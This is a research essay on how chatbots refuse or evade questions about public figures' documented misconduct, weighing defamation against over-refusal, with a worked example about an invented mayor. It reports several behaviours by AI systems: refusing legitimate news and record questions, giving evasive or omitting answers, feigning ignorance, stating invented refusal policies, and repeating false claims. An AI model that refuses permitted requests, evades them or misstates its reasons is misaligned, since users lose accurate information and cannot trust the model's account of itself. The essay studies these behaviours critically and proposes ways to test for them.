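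Using a model as the grader avoids the hamster problem but creates others. GPT-4 found partial refusals in 5.6 percent of Llama 2's replies to XSTest's safe questions, while human graders found them in 21.6 percent. GPT-4 also refused to classify 11 of another model's replies because they were so harmful. Newer graders are probably better at this, but Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that none of seven automated judges was best at both catching unsafe replies and not flagging safe ones.

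Even if every answer is graded correctly, the refusal rate depends on what researchers count. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) questioned models on 38 topics, with three simulated users for each. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 percent of the conversations, but it refused all three users on only 7.9 percent of the topics. The first figure is more relevant to a voter who asks once, while the second shows how often the model avoids a topic regardless of who asks.

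People can grade refusals quite consistently. In XSTest, two annotators agreed on 94 to 98 percent of each model's replies and settled the rest by discussion. Judging whether a reply about a bribery case is accurate and complete is harder, and some records are in dispute. Yang and colleagues use a third label, "disputed", for replies when a clear decision isn't possible. A test about public figures could use the same label for answers about a conviction under appeal.

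## What tests of chatbots on public figures have found

Chatbots rarely refuse to describe well-known politicians, but describing someone is easier than reporting an accusation against them. The main tests so far cover biographies, copied Wikipedia pages, political criticism and false claims in the news. None pairs questions about documented misconduct with similar-looking questions, so none can show how often chatbots refuse without good reason. They do show how often chatbots refuse related requests, and some results suggest why.

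### Descriptions of 2,371 political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure, covering 2,371 people in up to six languages. The models date from 2024 and come from companies in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. Each person had a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so they were all much better known than a small-town mayor.

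Another model compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia summary and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3 percent were refusals and 8.8 percent were mismatches, which the researchers call hallucinations. The models described the wrong person more than twice as often as they refused. For example, Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, described a boxer named Dmitry Pavlov instead of the Dmitry Pavlov on the list. A mix-up like this becomes defamatory if the other person has a criminal record, as the man confused with Jeffery Battle did.

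The grading was too coarse to catch most defamation. The grader had instructions to accept any reply that "vaguely" described the right person, even with wrong dates or places, so a biography with an invented conviction would probably have counted as a match. The grader also mislabelled a sensible reply as a refusal when Gemini pointed out that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

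Refusal rates also varied widely between models. GigaChat, from Russia's Sberbank, refused 33.5 percent of prompts in Russian, and YandexGPT refused 27 percent. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 0.2 percent, GPT-4o 0.4 percent and Mistral Large 1.6 percent. Most Western models in this test therefore very rarely refused to describe a famous politician.

Gemini was the main exception. Noels and colleagues ran it once with Google's default safety filters and once with every filter that a developer can disable turned off.

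| Share of prompts refused | Default filters | Adjustable filters off |
|---|---|---|
| All figures, prompts in English | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Figures born in the United States, all languages | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Figures born in other developed countries, all languages | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Figures born in China, all languages | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The filters probably explain most of the gap between the two columns, but they may not explain all of it, because the columns come from different versions of Gemini. For figures born in the United States, 7.7 of the 8.0 percentage points were error messages from Google's service, and only 0.3 points were refusals written by the model. A more cautious model would have written more refusals itself.

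The study doesn't report which type of harm the filters detected. A politician's biography can mention war, terrorism or sexual misconduct, and any of these could trigger a filter whether or not the text threatens anyone's reputation. The result shows that a safety filter can block descriptions of real people of clear public interest, but not that Google was trying to avoid defamation.

### Accusations that the models left out

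Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. Since they had no list of facts that each biography should contain, they inferred one from what the models had in common:

1. A grading model read each description and judged whether it said that the person had committed, or had fought against, each of 14 crimes in international law. These include genocide, corruption and drug trafficking.
2. If at least 80 percent of the models that gave a valid description mentioned the same crime, the researchers treated it as something a description should include.
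3. A model that described the person without mentioning that crime had made an omission.

The models agreed on at least one accusation against each of 310 people born in developed countries other than the United States. GPT-4o left out at least one of these accusations for 9 percent of the people.

The researchers did the same for praise, meaning statements that someone had fought against a crime. This gives a rough test of whether the models were avoiding defamation. A model that is nervous about damaging reputations should leave out accusations more often than praise, since nobody sues over a compliment. Adding up the study's regional results for English prompts gives these approximate rates:

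| Model | People with an agreed accusation left out | People with agreed praise left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 9% |
| Gemini, default filters | 7% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8% | 10% |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu) | 18% | 22% |

None of these models left out accusations much more often than praise, and three of the five left out praise more often. The length of the description seems to matter more. On average, Claude's and Wenxiaoyan's descriptions were only a little over a third as long as DeepSeek's, and a shorter description has to leave out more praise and more accusations.

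However, the method can detect when one model is more cautious than the others, but not when most of them are equally cautious. If most of the models left out a politician's corruption conviction because their developers feared lawsuits, there would be no agreed accusation, and the study would find no omission. The list of crimes also excludes ordinary ones such as sexual assault, the subject of several of the false accusations that led to complaints against developers.

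### A refusal that mentioned defamation

The most direct evidence comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). From July to September 2025, the researchers repeatedly gave models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, with the instruction "repeat after me". GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent.

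GPT-5 refused a page about the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The page names people who have been accused. GPT-5 replied that the page contained allegations about real individuals "that could be defamatory", and offered to give a neutral overview or help check specific claims. It also refused a page about the term "tech bro", which has a section on politics and Donald Trump, because it could not verify recent claims about real people.

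In the Weinstein case, GPT-5 appears to have withheld published information about public figures to avoid defamation, though a model's stated reason may not be the real one. It declined only to copy the page word for word and was still willing to discuss the subject, so a user who accepted its offer could have learned about particular cases. The concern about defamation has some legal basis, since under the repetition rule an accusation is not safe to repeat just because Wikipedia has published it. Dai and colleagues nevertheless doubt that Wikipedia's text exposes AI companies to much liability, and describe such refusals as a possible form of collateral censorship.

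The frequency of these refusals is also unclear. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited legal risk far more often than the earlier GPT model did, but their legal risk category also includes copyright and classified information, and they don't count defamation separately. GPT-5 refused only about one page in 80 for any reason, so refusals over defamation must have been rare on this task.

GPT-4.1's refusals were concentrated on pages about American political figures, especially Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This may partly reflect the length of the pages rather than a reluctance to discuss politicians. Articles about presidents tend to be long, and about 70 percent of all GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. But length can't fully explain the refusals, because GPT-4.1 refused a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China as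 too long, although it had repeated more than 380 longer ones.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a safety classifier that developers can run on prompts and replies. It flagged 2.4 percent of the pages, and 81.5 percent of the flags were for violence. One flagged page covered the sexual misconduct allegations against the musician Sean Combs. Another described the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and daughter. The subject matter triggered both flags, and the second page didn't accuse Biden of anything. Someone who saw only that a chatbot had blocked the page about Combs might easily have assumed that the reason was fear of a lawsuit.

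A single refusal is weak evidence because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 repeated a page about anti-abortion movements during regular monitoring, but refused 75 times when the researchers submitted the page another 100 times. They did not report resubmitting the Weinstein page to GPT-5, which might have repeated it on another attempt.

### Political leaders in different languages

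Some models refuse questions about a leader in one language and answer them in another. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later Gemini) responded to questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin's government, its opponents, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search provided the information.

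Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A chatbot designed to avoid defamation should have been at least as careful with claims about Navalny as with claims about Putin. Urman and Makhortykh found that Bard's behaviour generally followed censorship guidelines that, according to leaked data from the Russian company Yandex, had come from the Russian authorities. This doesn't show that Google adopted the guidelines, because a model trained on Russian text could have picked up the same pattern from Russian websites.

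Yandex's chatbot Alice provides a clearer example of a true answer being withdrawn. According to Euronews (2026), researchers asked Alice in English whether the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. Alice began to answer correctly, then replaced its response with a statement that it could not answer. ChatGPT's name filter also withdrew text that the system had already produced. But the question to Alice was about a state's conduct in a war, so Russia's restrictions on speech about the war are a much more likely cause than concern for any individual's reputation.

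### Requests to criticise leaders

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, is the most recent of these studies to focus on political leaders. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, with questions about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

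The models had to make a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution and write a satirical limerick about the same target. On average they refused 14 percent of these requests for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. The Board gives separate figures for most of the models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
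| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The plausible range is wide, from about 3 to 27, because the sample had only ten places. The models ran without the cloud providers' optional filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves, and an ordinary chatbot might refuse more often.

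These results show whether models will write criticism, not whether they will report factual records. A slogan such as "The prime minister has failed us" is an opinion and so isn't defamatory. A model could refuse to write a flyer with that slogan and still give a complete account of the prime minister's criminal record. The Board counts a flyer that is neutral about its target as a refusal, so a neutral summary of a leader's court cases could fail the test, and a flyer accusing the leader of an invented crime would pass.

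These laws are related to defamation in a broader sense. The Board cites a UNESCO figure that 160 countries still treat defamation as a crime. Thailand's lèse-majesté law punishes insults to the king, and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned it when refusing to write a flyer about the king. But such laws protect rulers from criticism in general, not just from damaging falsehoods.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each produced all five flyers criticising Donald Trump, who sued *The Wall Street Journal* over a single article. Claude Sonnet 4 also produced all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia or the king of Thailand. We might expect the models to be especially careful with Trump if fear of civil lawsuits were behind the refusals. A flyer can stick to opinions, so these results don't rule out more caution about Trump's legal record, but they suggest that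 these models had no general rule against damaging the reputation of a powerful person who might sue.

### Fewer refusals, more false claims

Tests of false news claims show what can happen when chatbots stop refusing. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims spreading online. It uses three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). A chatbot can debunk the claim, repeat it or decline to respond.

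NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from two Augusts. The debunking rates in this table are 100 percent minus the other two rates.

| Ten leading chatbots | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Over the year, refusals fell by 31 points, while debunking rose by 14 and false claims by 17. On these prompts, the end of refusals led to slightly more new errors than new corrections. The claims change from one audit to the next, so the 2025 set may have been harder. Developers had also connected chatbots to the web during the year, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out, and NewsGuard blames much of the increase in false claims on unreliable websites the chatbots found there.

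Chatbots can answer more questions without repeating more false claims. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10 percent of its replies, Gemini in about 17 percent, and ChatGPT in 40 percent. None of the chatbots declined to respond, so Claude and Gemini must have debunked many claims that ChatGPT repeated. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude repeated false claims in only two fewer replies than Gemini, but in nine fewer than ChatGPT.

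The overall rate has since improved to just over 28 percent for 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The public summary of the May edition gives no rate. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, found that search engines failed to challenge false narratives more often than chatbots did. This was despite a lenient standard for search engines, which failed only if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

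The claims NewsGuard tests resemble look-alike questions, because the correct reply is that the story is false. But many of them are about events rather than people, and the audits include no true claims. The audits can therefore show the harm of answering too readily but not the harm of refusing a question about a real conviction. They also overstate the risk to ordinary users, who are unlikely to write prompts designed to get around safeguards.

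Journalists found even more problems in answers to general news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of them. According to an EBU release (2025), 20 percent of the responses had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

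Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU and BBC study, affecting 31 percent of all responses and 72 percent of Gemini's. A poorly sourced statement can still be true, which may be why Gemini did badly in this study and fairly well in NewsGuard's audit. Sources matter almost as much as accuracy when a chatbot reports accusations against people. If it attributes a real bribery charge to the wrong document, the response could lose any protection from the fair report privilege, and the user may be unable to check the claim.

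An accompanying guide from the EBU and BBC lists "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" as a fault, alongside inaccurate sourcing and an overconfident tone. There are also signs that answers can improve without aiming for more refusals. ASIS International reports that the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51 percent in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37 percent in the comparable part of the later research.

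### What could explain the refusals

State restrictions on speech best explain many of the refusals about leaders outside the West. The Russian models refused most often in Russian. DeepSeek refused prompts about 5.8 percent of the Chinese-born figures in Noels and colleagues' test, compared with 0.8 percent of the American-born ones, and it refused about 31 percent of Wikipedia pages on topics sensitive in China. The Oversight Board's results suggest that such restrictions can influence American models too, perhaps through their training data. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places even though its laws permit criticism, which suggests that political sensitivity, as well as the law, affects some models' refusals.

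That explanation doesn't fit Gemini's default filters, which blocked descriptions of Americans more often than descriptions of Chinese or Russian figures. A policy on elections and domestic politics is a more plausible cause. Google had publicly confirmed some limits on political answers, and Urman and Makhortykh found that Gemini went beyond them. Gemini's refusal to name sitting presidents in March 2025 also fits such a policy. The Oversight Board's finding that models refused 41 percent of requests for political opinions about both the permissive and the restrictive places fits too, since a company that wants to appear neutral has reason to avoid taking sides anywhere.

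Privacy rules probably explain few of the refusals in these tests. Noels and colleagues asked about the public lives of famous people, and Gemini refused most often when the person was born in the United States, which has no general privacy law as strict as the European Union's. Privacy rules may well be why ChatGPT blocked some names, however, including David Mayer.

Some refusals were due to a lack of knowledge. When Noels and colleagues misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, Mistral replied that it had only its training data to rely on, and the grader counted this as a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether a refusal came from a lack of knowledge or a deliberate restriction. This problem is fairly small in their study because the subjects are famous, but lack of knowledge could be the main cause of refusals about local politicians, and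 often a good reason for them.

Avoiding defamation could still explain GPT-5's refusal to repeat the Weinstein page. It could also explain the behavior of Gemini's filters, because a wealthy American politician is both a sensitive political subject and someone who could sue Google in an American court. A policy on politics should block descriptions of senators with clean records about as often as those of senators with convictions, whereas a filter that reacts to damaging claims should mostly block the second group. Noels and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could compare Gemini's refusal rate for the 42 American-born figures with an agreed accusation against its rate for the rest. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about the cause, since accounts of crimes also contain violent details that set off other filters.

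## Telling warranted caution from evasion

A refusal rate doesn't show which refusals were mistakes. For example, "I can't discuss that person's legal history" may be the right reply to a question about a shopkeeper's old arrest but the wrong one to a question about a mayor's ethics fine.

### Good reasons for caution

Six features of a question justify some caution, though few of them justify a refusal:

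- The person is private. The shopkeeper's arrest could drive away customers without telling the public anything it needs to know, so the model may decline.
- Several people share the name. The model should ask which one the user means, or make clear whom its source describes.
- The accusation has no reliable source. If it appears only on an anonymous blog, the model can reply that it found no reliable report.
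- The record may have changed. The model should look for a later ruling or give the date of its information.
- The question contains a false premise. If a user asks why the mayor went to prison, the model should reply that the mayor didn't.
- The user wants an invented or exaggerated accusation. The model should decline that part and offer to write what the record supports.

How much caution is right depends on whom a wrong guess would harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives an example in which a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The preferred reply assumes the user means Rochester, New York, and mentions the assumption. That works because a wrong guess would waste only a moment of the user's time. If someone asks whether "Jeffery Battle" went to prison, a wrong guess could label an innocent man a terrorist, so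 the model should find out which man the user means before it answers.

Damage to someone's reputation is not enough reason to withhold a documented fact, because a statement has to be false to be defamatory. When a mayor is fined for an ethics violation, the fine hurts the mayor's reputation because of what the mayor did. A rule against reporting damaging facts would also give the most protection to officials with the worst records, since serious misconduct does the most damage. Some details in a court file do deserve protection, such as a witness's address or a victim's medical history, but a model can leave those out and still report the verdict.

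### Six questions about the mayor

The invented mayor received an ethics fine in 2019 for an undeclared gift, was charged with bribery in 2021 and was acquitted in 2022. The charging document alleged that a builder paid the mayor $20,000 in return for a zoning permit.

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer | Defamatory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an ethics board fine the mayor? | "Yes, in 2019, for failing to declare a gift." | "I can't discuss legal matters involving individuals." | "Yes, for taking bribes." |
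| Did prosecutors charge the mayor? | "Yes, with bribery in 2021. A court acquitted the mayor in 2022." | "The mayor has no criminal convictions." | "Yes, and the mayor pleaded guilty." |
| Did a court convict the mayor? | "No. A court acquitted the mayor of bribery in 2022." | "Court cases are complicated. The courthouse may be able to help." | "Yes, in 2022." |
| What did the prosecution allege? | "The charging document alleged that the mayor took $20,000 from a builder for a zoning permit. A court acquitted the mayor." | "Nobody proved the allegations, so I can't repeat them." | "The mayor took $20,000 from a builder for a zoning permit." |
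| Is the mayor corrupt? | "That depends on what you count as corruption. An ethics board fined the mayor over an undeclared gift in 2019, and a court acquitted the mayor of bribery in 2022." | "People have different views about every politician." | "Yes. The mayor sells zoning permits." |
| Write an article saying the mayor took bribes. | "I can't present that as fact, because a court acquitted the mayor. Here is an article about the fine, the charge and the acquittal." | "I can't write about real people." | An article that describes the bribes as fact |

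A charge is a formal accusation, and a conviction is a court's finding of guilt. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove its case. It doesn't establish that the builder never paid the mayor, but no court finding supports the claim that the mayor took a bribe. "The mayor escaped conviction" hints at guilt, while "the court cleared the mayor of all wrongdoing" overstates the acquittal, because the trial did not cover the gift.

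A good answer about the prosecution's case uses almost the same words as a defamatory one, but it attributes the allegation to the charging document and mentions the acquittal. The user asked what prosecutors alleged, which can be answered from public documents whether or not the allegation was true, so the evasive answer is unwarranted even though it sounds principled.

"Is the mayor corrupt?" is harder because it asks for a judgement. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The preferred reply describes what reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations, one that presents a motive as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation. By the same standard, a model should not declare the mayor corrupt or evade the question by saying only that opinions differ.

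The right response to the last request depends on what the user is writing. A model can help argue that the mayor should resign over the undeclared gift, since that is an opinion based on a true fact. Satire is less clear. OpenAI lets its models invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. But later readers of an article about the mayor's bribes may not know it began as satire, so the joke would have to be obvious from the text itself.

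### Forms of evasion

Evasive replies often contain no refusal. *Refusal Steering*, which examined how Chinese models handle politically sensitive questions, lists four forms: an official narrative, a persuasive counter-narrative, a change of subject and an omission. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking praised the Chinese government's approach to the internet and never openly declined to answer. The paper doesn't concern defamation, but its categories fit a user's question about the mayor's whole record:

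- Official narrative: "The mayor's office is committed to the highest ethical standards."
- Counter-narrative: "Accusations against mayors usually come from rivals, so it's better to judge them by results."
- Change of subject: "The mayor is best known for rebuilding the town library."
- Omission: "A court acquitted the mayor of bribery in 2022."

A model can also pretend not to know something or give an untrue reason for declining. Every short answer leaves something out, so an omission isn't always evasive. OpenAI describes lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". By that standard, an answer about a court case can leave out the judge's name but not the fine.

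An open refusal is usually better than any of these, because the user at least knows that the chatbot has not answered and can look elsewhere. When a model has confidential instructions to protect, OpenAI ranks a good answer first, then a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, last, revealing the confidential information. The company does allow a model to feign ignorance in a few cases, such as to protect those instructions or to withhold details that would help someone make a chemical weapon. But in its own example about private details, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5, and the model should openly decline and explain that either answer could reveal something private. A chatbot has even less reason to feign ignorance about a public ethics ruling.

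### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A chatbot's explanation for a refusal may be invented. In the Oversight Board's tests of political criticism, some models cited general policies against criticising named world leaders, such as Xi Jinping and Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The same models then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning any such policy. As far as the Board could tell, the policies did not exist. It concluded that a model's stated reasons can offer clues about its training but can't reliably explain its behaviour.

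Other reasons are too broad to fully explain a refusal because they apply equally to requests that the model accepts. Claude Opus 4 declined one request partly because people might use the material "in ways I cannot predict or control", which is true of almost any text, including the many that Claude is willing to write.

Over-refusal caused by concern about defamation is hard to identify from a model's replies. A model that replies "this could be defamatory" may have learned that phrase as a plausible way to decline. It could also refuse out of concern about defamation while citing privacy or giving no reason. Counting the replies that mention defamation could therefore overstate or understate the problem.

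A stated rule can still be useful because a user can test it. If a chatbot claims that it never discusses criminal charges against named officials, the user can ask about a senator whose trial was front-page news. If the chatbot then discusses the charges, its description of the rule was wrong.

### Tests an outsider can run

A tester without access to a model's training data can still narrow down the reason for a refusal. They should ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation, because a model may answer a question on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Suppose a model refuses a certain question 40 percent of the time, whatever name it contains. If a tester asks it once about each of two mayors, the model will refuse for only one of them 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and the tester may wrongly conclude that the name matters. Ten refusals out of ten for one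 mayor and none out of ten for the other would almost never happen if the name made no difference.

The tester can paste in the ethics ruling and ask for a summary, then repeat the request with a made-up name in place of the mayor's. If the model consistently summarises only the second version, the name made the difference. The cause could be a name filter or greater caution about all real politicians, and testing a genuine ruling about another politician would help to separate the two. Putting another politician's name into the mayor's ruling would be a bad idea because it would create a false record about a real person.

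Changing the name without supplying a document is a weaker test, because the model may have more information about one mayor than the other. Even a consistent difference in its answers doesn't show that anyone complained or threatened to sue.

One test is to give the model the court document. If it still won't say whether the court acquitted the mayor, the reason can't be a lack of information. It may be a rule about accusations or a safety classifier that reacts to words in the document. OpenAI asks its models to summarise, translate or analyse most material that users provide, even some that the models should not produce themselves, such as a list of names and phone numbers from an alumni directory. Refusing to summarise a public verdict would clearly fall short of that standard.

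If the model answers once it has the document, its first refusal could have two explanations. It may have lacked information about the case, which would make abstaining sensible. Or it may have had the information but refused to discuss an accusation without a source, which would possibly be too cautious.

**A tester can check a chatbot's claim of ignorance by asking a neutral question that needs the same knowledge.** If a chatbot claims to know nothing about a mayor's legal history, the tester can start a new conversation and ask which notable trials took place at the county courthouse in 2022. If the chatbot describes the mayor's acquittal, its claim of ignorance was false. The test doesn't work if the question contains the fact being tested. For example, "Which judge acquitted the mayor?" reveals the acquittal, so a reply that mentions it doesn't show that the chatbot already knew.

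This test can't show that the chatbot meant to deceive. A model may recall a fact when asked one way but not when the wording changes, much as a person may recognise a name they couldn't have recalled unprompted. An answer that omits the trial also proves little, because the model might not have treated it as notable.

**Repeating the question in another language** can show whether the model has access to the information. If it describes the fine in Spanish but declines in English, it does, and something about the English version is stopping it from answering. Bard's refusals to answer questions about Putin in Russian followed this pattern. The cause could be a filter that works better in one language, or training data that treats the subject differently. But if the model answers only in Spanish because the fine appeared mainly in Spanish-language newspapers, the English reply may be honest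 abstention. Testers should also keep their location the same. The Oversight Board sent all its requests from an Australian internet address, so the differences it found between countries could not have come from where the user seemed to be.

The tests are more informative together. A chatbot that claims ignorance, describes the trial when asked about the courthouse, and refuses to summarise the verdict is probably reacting to the accusation. The tester could check whether it reacts to damage to the mayor's reputation by supplying two similar rulings about the mayor, one imposing a fine and one dismissing a complaint. If the chatbot summarises only the dismissal, it is treating unfavourable rulings differently. But that doesn't prove that its developer was trying to prevent defamation, because a general preference for positive statements would produce the same result.

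### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's published rules give its models little reason to withhold the mayor's record. The 2025 Model Spec lists many situations in which a model should not fully comply with a request, including ones involving privacy, copyright and hateful content, but the list has no section on defamation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes this part of the document as covering all the reasons the company intends its models to refuse. Elsewhere, the Spec gives inaccurate, damaging information about a person as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, and its suggested remedies include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

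The privacy rule is the most likely source of confusion. OpenAI tells models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, but allows information about public figures that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". If a user asks for the Toronto mayor's phone number, the model should give the office number and withhold the personal one. Treating the office number as private too counts as a violation.

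An ethics fine is generally public, but disclosing it could cost the mayor an election. If a model treats that as harm, it might read the privacy rule as a reason to refuse. The phone number example suggests that OpenAI was thinking of intrusions into private life, and another section, "No topic is off limits", would count against a refusal. There, OpenAI tells models not to avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive or controversial. If a user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square, a flat refusal is a violation, and so is a pleasant description of the square that never mentions the 1989 massacre. Responding to a question about the mayor's record with praise for the town library would be a very similar evasion to that description.

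If local law requires a model to leave something out, OpenAI wants the model to say what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT's old error message for blocked names gave neither piece of information, though the filter predates this version of OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "Why did the mayor go to prison?" In October the company reorganised the rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as including being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. In the mayor example, those affected could include both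 the mayor and the town's voters.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. One change could encourage caution about people, because OpenAI's explanation of what its highest-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz considers this a change for the worse. It shouldn't affect answers about a published fine, which isn't private, but a model that applies the privacy rule too broadly might become more reluctant to give them. Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick.

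Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution treats privacy as one of many values for Claude to weigh, and counts needless refusal as a real downside. Claude should share relevant information by default, but risks to other people can outweigh this. The constitution's high standard of honesty also means that Claude should generally avoid deliberate vagueness and should not give a weaker answer while pretending to do its best. If Claude declines, it should say so, but it doesn't always have to give a reason.

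Outsiders can check OpenAI's approach more easily because they can compare a reply with a worked example, such as the phone number. Anthropic's approach may handle cases that no example covers better, such as a mayor who has returned to private life, but reasonable readers could disagree about whether Claude weighed the values correctly. OpenAI also lists avoiding legal and reputational harm to itself among its goals, and Anthropic asks Claude to consider such harm to Anthropic when deciding how to act. Either instruction could make a model more cautious about someone who has threatened to sue, though neither requires it to withhold true facts about a politician.

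### The case for stricter caution

A false accusation can hurt someone who has never used a chatbot. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could accept the risk of errors in answers to his own questions, but other people might have asked about him without his knowledge. A user who gets a refusal can usually search elsewhere, while the person falsely accused may never find out. Small error rates also matter at scale. If a chatbot answered a million questions a day about people's records and invented an accusation in one of every thousand answers, it would make a thousand false accusations a day.

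OpenAI's 2025 rules do not fully reflect this concern. The passage on how a model should decide whether to express uncertainty covers the consequences for a user who relies on a wrong answer, but doesn't mention the person the answer describes. The new emphasis on "those affected" may help correct this.

This is a good argument against unsupported accusations, but a much weaker one against reporting documented facts. In the earlier calculation that counted everyone's losses, a model should answer if it is at least 71 percent sure. If a false accusation does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 97 percent. At that threshold, a model that is relying on memory and is 85 percent sure of the mayor's record should not answer, but one that has checked the court documents and is 98 percent sure still should.

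When the ruling is already in the conversation, the model only has to report it accurately, so doubts about its memory don't justify refusing. Someone who favours stricter caution could object that models are often wrong about how sure they are. That is a serious objection to trusting a model's memory, and a good reason to require a source the user can open.

A chatbot's refusal to answer can also hurt people who have never used one. If it won't discuss the bribery case, the mayor loses the benefit of the acquittal. If voters don't learn about the fine, the town may be governed by someone it would otherwise have voted out.

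Stricter caution is easiest to justify for private people and minor officials when the model has no access to records. The user loses little, because the model could reliably have told them little, and the person described may have no practical way to correct a mistake. The case for answering grows stronger as a politician becomes more powerful and their record better documented.

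## Training for answers that are both accurate and useful

A chatbot should report what a mayor's record supports and abstain when it has no reliable information. Several training methods aim for something similar, but researchers have tested them mostly on exam questions, trivia and requests for dangerous help. One project trained a model on a small set of prompts about the public records of named people. None of the results below covers accusations against public figures separately.

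### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI blames leaderboards that rank models by accuracy alone in its plain-language version of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate*.

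Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, an error loses 9 points. A model that is 85 percent sure of the mayor's record from memory would average 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5 by answering, so it should abstain. If it checks the court documents and becomes 98 percent sure, it would average 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8, so it should answer.

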